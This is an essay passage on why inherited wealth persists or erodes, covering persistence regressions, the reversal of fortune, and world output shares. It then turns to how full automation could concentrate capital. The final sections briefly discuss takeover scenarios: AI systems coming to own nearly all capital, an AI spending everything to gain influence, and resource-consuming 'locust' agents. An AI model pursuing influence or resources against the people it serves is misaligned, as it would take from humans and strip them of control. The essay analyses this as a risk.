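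The ancestry-adjusted scores for 1500 can statistically account for 78% of the gap in log income between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. That 78% may include some of the effects of slavery and colonial rule, because a lead in ships and guns allowed Europeans to impose both.

The order of the leading regions has also changed. In 1000 BC the Middle East and China scored 0.95 and 0.90, while Western Europe scored 0.65. By 1500 Western Europe was slightly ahead of China and well ahead of the Middle East. *Another, Simpler Look* compares eight to eleven regions over as many as ten millennia and likewise finds that their ranking stays fairly stable only for limited periods.

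### The reversal of fortune

Former European colonies seem to show the opposite of persistence. In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) used urbanization and population density as signs of prosperity in 1500, since only productive farming could feed many people who didn't farm. The Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires were among the richest societies of the time, but the countries now on their territory are far poorer than the United States or Australia.

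Among 41 former colonies with data on towns, the half that was less urban in 1500 had about twice the other half's income per head in 1995. The gap between sparsely and densely populated places is about the same in a sample of 91 former colonies.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the reversal by the institutions that Europeans set up. In densely populated places, the colonisers could take over existing tax and tribute systems or force people to work in mines and plantations, so they kept power and property in a few hands. In emptier places, they settled in large numbers and gave themselves secure property rights. The reversal came in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when investment in industry by a broad part of the population began to bring returns. This timing counts against explanations based on climate or farming, because European farming methods had reached North America much earlier.

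Not everyone accepts that there was a reversal. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) uses a measure of urbanisation that covers more places, and finds a weak positive relation between prosperity before colonisation and prosperity now. It also argues that population density should be measured only on land that people could farm. In Egypt, for example, nearly everyone has always lived on a thin strip beside the Nile, so a figure based on the country's whole area understates how densely people lived.

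Even if the reversal is real, it is compatible with the persistence that Comin and colleagues found. Their sample includes Europe, which was advanced in 1500 and is rich today, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues look only at places that Europeans colonised. More importantly, the reversal is about territories, while the persistence is about peoples. In 1900 people of European descent made up about 30% of the population in the less urban half of the former colonies, and 6% in the more urban half. Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, used the same indicators as Acemoglu and colleagues and found a reversal among territories but persistence among the descendants of the people who had lived there.

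This does not establish why the settler countries grew rich, because the settlers brought both their institutions and their skills. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the reversal remains even without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which suggests that mass settlement does not fully explain it.

A territory's prosperity does not show whether its original inhabitants kept their share. North America went from one of the poorer parts of the world to the richest, but, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out in a footnote, much of its native population did not survive colonisation. The survivors lost nearly all their land. Native peoples could not copy the settlers' resistance to smallpox, and the settlers' main strategy was to take what native peoples owned.

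### Cities and regions that recovered

Prosperity is easier to follow within a country, because national laws are roughly the same everywhere. In *The Persistence of (Subnational) Fortune*, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2016) compared regions within countries across the Americas. Regions with dense native populations before Columbus tend to be densely populated today and to have higher incomes than other regions of the same country. Mexico City, for example, stands on the ruins of the Aztec capital.

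Geography explains some of this, because native peoples had already settled the most fertile and accessible places. But colonists also built their towns near existing populations, for labour, trade and defence, and those towns attracted more people. The finding doesn't contradict the reversal between countries, because Mexico could fall behind Canada while the valley of Mexico stayed ahead of the rest of Mexico.

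Here too, the valley stayed prosperous, but most of the people who owned it in 1600 were not heirs of those who had owned it in 1500.

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed about half of their buildings, but most of the residents survived. Davis and Weinstein (2002) compared the growth of cities that had suffered more and less damage in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*. The typical city regained its former size relative to the others within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their earlier growth paths.

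The recovery of the bombed cities resembles that of families after confiscation. The bombs destroyed houses and factories but left the harbours, the rail routes and the reasons for living there. Many residents had fled to the countryside and could come back, often to land they still owned. Unlike most evidence about recovery, this evidence concerns shares, since a city that regains its relative size has regained its share of the urban population. But Davis and Weinstein measured population, not wealth, so a city could have recovered fully while many of its old property owners did not.

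### Persistence that may be an illusion

Many studies of this kind report results far too strong to be luck. The usual measure is the t-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). Researchers normally take anything above about 2 as evidence of an effect. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides, examines 25 studies. Fourteen report a t-statistic above 3.3, which should happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, and six report one above 5.1, which should happen less than once in a million.

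These odds are valid only if each place is independent evidence, which neighbouring places are not. Suppose a researcher compares medieval churches with modern incomes in 100 Italian towns. Incomes are higher in the north, so anything that was more common there will appear to predict them. Even without this north-south difference, two towns ten miles apart have so much in common that the second adds little evidence.

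The economist Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with random noise in which nearby places had similar values, as they do in real data. In most of the studies, the regression often fitted better with the noise than with the historical variable.

Conley and Kelly (2024) show how this happens in a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value from two unrelated maps of noise. The usual method gave a t-statistic above 2 in 38% of simulations and above 4 in 8%, although there was no real relationship between the values. The noise was so smooth that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns provided only as much information as about 12 independent ones.

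They then took one leading regression from each of 30 published studies. About a third of the results lost significance when they added simple controls for location, such as world region. Next they used a flexible surface to remove broader geographical patterns, and calculated the uncertainty from usually four very large groups of neighbouring places. After that, only 2 of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level, and two or three more at the 10% level.

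The estimates were also unstable across regions. When Conley and Kelly divided the places in each study into three groups, the effect was reversed in at least one group in about two thirds of the studies, and in all three groups in one study.

Conley and Kelly's tests weaken the evidence on both sides of the argument about nations. After simple controls for location, the reversal of fortune has a p-value of 0.19, meaning that a relation at least that strong would turn up about one time in five if no real relation existed. After the full correction, the p-value is 0.80. The link between technology in 1000 BC and present income also disappears, but Comin and colleagues had already said that it was not robust. Conley and Kelly did not test Comin and colleagues' much stronger result for technology in 1500.

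Persistence researchers can fairly answer that the correction is severe. With only four groups, a t-statistic must exceed 3.2 to be significant, so the method will miss many real effects. Controlling for world region also removes the differences between continents that a theory of deep roots is supposed to explain, although the result for 1500 held with continent controls in the original paper. Many of the 30 studies also offer other evidence, such as archival work on how an old institution affected later ones, which Conley and Kelly did not try to judge.

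Conley and Kelly accept that an insignificant result doesn't prove that history had no effect. They say the available data often can't distinguish a large effect from a trivial one. That seems right for comparisons of countries, because there are few of them and neighbouring countries have usually shared a climate, a religion and a conqueror. The Japanese evidence is less affected because Davis and Weinstein could compare each city with its own past.

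### Shares of world output

The table shows countries' shares of the world economy, which none of these studies measures. The shares up to 2001 are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, from his *The World Economy: Historical Statistics* (2003). The 2024 shares are rounded figures from the International Monetary Fund's World Economic Outlook database. Both sources adjust for differences in prices between countries.

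| Year | China | India | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 32.9% | 16.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 1870 | 17.1% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| 1913 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| 1950 | 4.6% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| 1973 | 4.6% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 22.1% |
| 2001 | 12.3% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 21.4% |
| 2024 | about 19% | about 8% | about 2% | about 15% |

The early figures are very uncertain, even though they are given to decimal places. Nobody calculated China's output in 1820, so Maddison combined population estimates with a rough guess at income per head. If he overestimated China's output by a quarter, its true share was about 28%. Borders also change between rows. India includes present-day Pakistan and Bangladesh until 1913, and Britain includes all of Ireland. The last row uses newer price comparisons than the others. At market exchange rates, which better reflect what a country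 can buy abroad, the United States had about 26% of world output in 2024 and China about 17%.

The broad movements are too large for these problems to explain. By Maddison's estimates, China's output was slightly higher in 1950 than in 1820. It lost six sevenths of its share of world output because the rest of the world grew, and it was still one of the six largest economies in 1950. Britain's share has fallen by about three quarters since 1870, even though its output has grown more than tenfold.

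A country's share of world output is its share of the world's people multiplied by its income relative to the world average. In 1950 the United States had about 6% of the world's people and 4.5 times the average income, so its share of output was 27%. Today it has a little over 4% of the people and about 3.6 times the average income, so its share is 15%. More than half of the fall comes from slower population growth, and no choice of technology or investment would have prevented that part.

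China's income per head was about 90% of the world average in 1820 and about 20% in 1950, and is now slightly above average. Its share of world output is still well below its 1820 level because its share of the world's population has halved.

### How followers copied the leaders

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its industry. Until 1824 it banned skilled workers from emigrating to practise their trades abroad, and until 1843 it banned the export of many kinds of machinery. The laws worked badly. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of the spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789, and was soon building them in Rhode Island. Manufacturers on the Continent smuggled in machines and hired British mechanics.

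Copying lets a poor country grow faster than a rich one, because it can adopt in a few years what rich countries took generations to invent. Japan did this after 1868, when its new government hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. South Korea and Taiwan followed in the 1960s, and China from the late 1970s. Only countries that still had a lot to copy have sustained growth of 7% a year, which doubles output every decade.

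Most of the world took a long time to copy, which is strange if copying is so profitable. Some rulers refused. Foreign merchants opened China's first commercial railway near Shanghai in 1876, and the authorities bought it the next year and tore it up. In other cases a foreign power obstructed copying. From 1896 the colonial government of India taxed the cloth of Indian mills at the same rate as imported cloth, so that Lancashire's exports would not be at a disadvantage.

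But owning the machines was often not enough to catch up. Clark, who later wrote the surname studies, compared cotton mills around the world in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). By 1910, mills in many countries used much the same equipment, yet one New England worker did as much as nearly six in India, China or Japan. Clark ruled out differences in training and management and attributed the gap to local culture. Japan's rapid rise soon afterwards suggests that whatever had held its workers back could change within a generation or two.

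Poor countries now get new technology much sooner, but they still use less of it. Comin and colleagues took ten technologies, including electricity, telephones and tractors, and measured how many years earlier the United States had used each one as much as a given country did in the late 20th century. China's lag averaged two thirds of the time since a technology was invented. At that lag, it would use a 90-year-old technology about as much as Americans had 60 years earlier. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that the delay before a technology first reaches poor countries has shrunk over the past two centuries, while the gap in how widely people use it has grown. They estimate that these two trends account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries.

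For most of the 20th century, poor countries as a group did not catch up with rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, find that this has changed. Between 1985 and 1995, a country twice as rich as another grew on average about a third of a percentage point faster each year, but between 2005 and 2015 it grew about half a point slower. Growth had sped up in poorer countries and slowed in the richest.

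Kremer and colleagues also found that many things economists associate with growth, including schooling, economic policies and political institutions, had become more alike across countries. Poor countries had been copying these as well as technology, which fits the idea that they catch up once they have what they need to use the technology. But the policies may have improved because the countries were growing.

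In a published comment, Acemoglu and Molina dispute that convergence has sped up. They argue that the trend disappears once the comparison accounts for lasting differences between countries. Poorer countries did grow faster on average after 2000. Acemoglu and Molina's objection concerns why incomes converged and whether a given poor country can expect to catch up.

At the pace of 2005–2015, the typical gap between a rich and a poor country would take about a century to halve, but a decade when China's customers and suppliers grew fast is a weak basis for such a long forecast. If copying did continue until incomes were equal everywhere, each country's share of output would equal its share of the world's people. The United States would have about 4%. It would lose nearly three quarters of its present share, even if its companies kept inventing as much as ever, because everyone else would have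 learned to do what it does.

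## Whether the historical limits on inherited fortunes would survive full automation

Many of the forces that wore down old fortunes depended on human work. Wage earners saved enough to own a large part of national wealth, and founders built companies that outgrew inherited money. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen to fortunes under full automation, which they define as having plenty of machines that can provide every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still have jobs, even well-paid ones, but their work wouldn't be necessary for production. They make no claim about when this will happen.

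### Capital that doesn't need workers

Trammell and Patel think capital accumulation limited itself in the past because people had to operate the equipment. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, but a robot can work without a human operator. If robots can also build and repair robots, every owner can reinvest heavily without pushing returns down or wages up, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

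Incomes would then become at least as unequal as wealth. The American Gini index is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the index to go well above 0.75, because the assets that would gain most from automation belong to fewer people. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

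Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Cheap houses contribute nothing to making chips or robots, so they could lose value relative to assets that do. Waldenström credits homes with much of the 20th-century fall in top wealth shares, so a drop in their relative value would undo some of that levelling. Pensions should hold up better, since pension funds own shares.

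Newcomers would also lose their best route to great wealth, which is founding or joining a start-up. In the past, even an investor who backed every successful start-up had to share the gains with founders and early employees, because nobody can own a future founder. But someone could own an AI system that starts companies. The owner would get the founder's stake as well as the investor's, and could leave the system to her children.

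Poor countries have caught up by giving underused workers better equipment and methods. If machines no longer need workers, a country with a tenth of America's capital per person would stay at roughly a tenth of America's income per person, even if it copied American technology perfectly. Oil or minerals might help some countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

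### The same adviser but different savings

Full automation would make the strategy-stealing assumption more plausible in one respect, because everyone could use the same software to invest. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises an argument that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, so each person's share of wealth would stay where it was when people stopped working.

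This follows only if everyone also saves at the same rate. Suppose two people start with 100 each and both earn 10% a year. She reinvests 90% of her return and he reinvests 60% of his, so her wealth grows by 9% a year and his by 6%. After 50 years she has about 7,400 and he has about 1,800, so she holds 80% of their combined wealth, and after 100 years she holds 94%. She has to live more frugally than he does only for about the first 50 years, because by then the 1% of her wealth that she spends each year is about as much as the 4% of his that he spends.

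Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, which would speed this up. At a return of 50%, the same saving habits would give her 80% of the wealth in about 13 years. He also couldn't make up the difference by working. They think that if someone squandered a fortune in such a world, neither he nor his heirs could ever recover.

Trammell and Patel conclude that the world would eventually belong to people who start out very rich, save almost everything, take risks roughly in line with the Kelly criterion and bind their heirs to do the same. Rich investors might also keep earning higher returns, because they can afford more advice and can buy into private companies. If a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little by listing its shares for everyone else. But AI might make it cheaper to pool small savings or to value private companies,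 so they are unsure whether the gap in returns would widen.

### Which of the old limits would last

Full automation would weaken the link between a family's skills and its income. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords got ahead again partly because employers valued their education. If employers no longer needed people, neither a family that had lost its property nor a talented child from a poor family could get ahead through work. In Trammell and Patel's account, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on.

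Dividing an estate would still make each heir poorer than the founder without reducing the family's total wealth. The division would matter more to heirs who couldn't add wages to their inheritance. Longer lives would delay it.

Overspending would become a much more important limit on inherited fortunes, so rich families would have more reason to put their wealth in perpetual trusts. An AI trustee might follow its instructions more faithfully than a human one. The 5% payout rule for American foundations would hardly slow the growth of a foundation that earned 50% a year.

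The role of luck is harder to predict. Gomez's displacement term depends on how much fortunes vary among rich households. If AI advisers gave everyone similar, well-diversified portfolios, fortunes would vary less and the richest families would be harder to overtake. But people far behind would have a reason to gamble. Trammell and Patel recommend unusually risky investments to anyone who wants to catch up with the richest, while warning that most who try will go bust. A few would succeed, so there could still be some turnover at the top.

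Existing owners might also fail to buy the right assets. One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence to AI, predicts that AI systems will end up owning nearly all capital. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than human investors which ones to buy. Human heirs would then resemble British landowners who held on to wheat land while others built factories, but would have much less time to adapt.

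### Whether workers would keep a share

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that in every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers this an extreme case, arguing that capital can take nearly all income only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital outgrows the workforce forever. For capital to keep outgrowing the workforce, returns must stay high enough for people to keep saving, however much capital exists. If land, energy or some other input eventually runs short, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 60% to 80% of income.

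Albrecht also points out that as machines get better at replacing workers, older machines become obsolete. Suppose savers want a 3% annual return and a chip loses 30% of its value each year. A $100 chip must then bring in $33 a year, while a $100 machine that loses 7% of its value each year must bring in only $10. Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because chips lose value partly when newer ones do more for the same price, so the money an owner reinvests buys more computing each year.

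Some work might remain because customers want a person to do it. The economist Alex Imas suggests looking at what billionaires buy today. Someone replying on his site objects that this only shows how people spend extra money on goods that already exist, while new technology keeps adding other things to buy. If machines make most of the new goods, people could spend more than they do today on services performed by people, even as those services take up a smaller share of their budgets.

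Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. For example, if output triples while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, workers' total pay rises by half. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that a declining labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

All of this is more reassuring about workers' incomes than about shares of wealth. Albrecht's benchmark assumes that households are equally patient. If some households are content with a return of 3% and others want 5%, the patient ones will keep accumulating capital until the return falls to 3%. At that return, the others would rather spend what they own. Most of the capital would end up with the patient households, even if workers still received a third of all income.

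### Contests that can destroy the prize

Taylor's symmetry argument assumes a fixed total, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. Wei Dai has since described a game in which the total isn't fixed. A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice with the same odds. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

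Each player values winning at 3 and a double loss at 0. A also values B's victory at 2, while B gets nothing if A wins. If A passes, B will press, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. That outcome is worth 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

A had the same button as B and the first chance to use it. A lost because it cared more about avoiding a double loss, and it would have pressed if it had valued B's victory at less than 1.8. Since neither player took the risk, someone who saw only the result might think A simply gave the prize away.

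Wei Dai also thinks that a race to settle space could use up much of what the winners hoped to gain. In his example, two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which is divided in proportion to the resources each puts into the race. Each does best to use half of what it owns, so they split the second galaxy evenly but together lose a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources. Their relative shares don't change, but both would have been better off without the race. Others in the discussion doubted that a real race would use up so much, because a small fraction of a galaxy's energy might be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed.

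The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden sorted most of Christiano's list of possible failures into three categories. Some happen because the total isn't fixed, as in Wei Dai's game. Small groups can also gain by leaving others to pay for precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and protects resources worth 5. A group that owns 90% of those resources protects 4.5 of its own, so it will pay. A group that owns 10% would protect only 0.5, which is less than the cost, so it will wait for the larger group to pay. The small group's share then rises slightly because only the larger group paid.

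Other failures happen because some goals are easier to pursue than others. For example, it may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that serve a goal if someone can check the results, and to unite people around a goal if it is simple. The third group of failures happens because people want things other than long-run influence, as landowners did when they spent their rents on great houses. Finnveden left value drift out of his classification, although Christiano considers it the most obvious historical failure.

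### Values that compete badly

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether good values can compete in the long run, even if people learn to make AI systems pursue them. He is fairly optimistic about races that hurt everyone, because all sides have a reason to agree to avoid them. He worries more about "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They have no reason to agree to stop a race, because they don't mind the waste.

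If one of the rivals in Wei Dai's example is a locust, it will burn its entire half of the first galaxy. The other rival's best response is to burn about 41% of its own half, and the locust then wins about 71% of the second galaxy. The other rival could match the locust by burning everything too, but would then have nothing left of the first galaxy.

Good values may be a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. People who refuse to lie or to cause suffering can't copy a strategy that requires either, and people who stop to reflect may lose to rivals who don't. Carlsmith also warns against taking too much comfort from the success of liberal societies, since a century of evidence covers only a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

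How much locusts could take depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would. On that estimate, ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is reluctant to rely on such guesses.

### Taxing or stopping a minority

Christiano's answer to some of these problems is that a majority can stop a minority's harmful strategy instead of copying it. In one of his examples, an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence, but the majority could take some of it back by taxing savers. Parliament similarly banned plans like Thellusson's and later taxed the great estates.

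Trammell and Patel favour a progressive worldwide tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum amount, as American foundations already have to do. If everyone had to spend at least 40% of their return, the two savers in the earlier example would each keep half of their combined wealth. If governments permanently capped the gap between rich and poor, a group's share would depend mostly on how many children its members had.

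Taxing capital could hurt workers as long as people depend on wages. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on income from capital means firms must pay them 5%. Firms then use less equipment, and workers produce and earn less. Albrecht argues that the conditions that let capital accumulate without limit also make it easy for savers to avoid the tax, by saving less or investing elsewhere. A worldwide tax would stop them from investing elsewhere, but they could still save less. Once nobody depends on wages, the main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

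They are more worried about capital moving abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new savings in the other. At a 5% return, she has twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Robots could also work in places with few people, or at sea and in space, beyond any country's borders. Other governments can put pressure on a tax haven today because its economy is small, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow them all.

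Barring certain groups from competing would require much more power than taxing them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need strong limits on locust-like values, but he fears that whoever enforced those limits could become a tyrant, or protect incumbents and halt progress as guilds and monopolies have done. Venice's council shows how easily a group that can exclude rivals may use that power to enrich itself.

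The majority also needs to keep its political power. According to one theory, democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise, and full automation would end that dependence. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to cause destruction also gives people power, and that AI may give more people this ability, for example by helping them make biological weapons. They think that if democracy survived, redistribution would be easier than it is now, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

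The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author finds this unconvincing. An engineered disease would do little harm to a state run by machines, and a government that feared such attacks would have a reason to keep its population small. The co-author's argument seems stronger. Britain's majority could tax the landowners partly because the economy and the army needed its cooperation, which it could withhold without killing anyone. A population that could only threaten to release a disease would have to endanger itself whenever it wanted to raise a tax.
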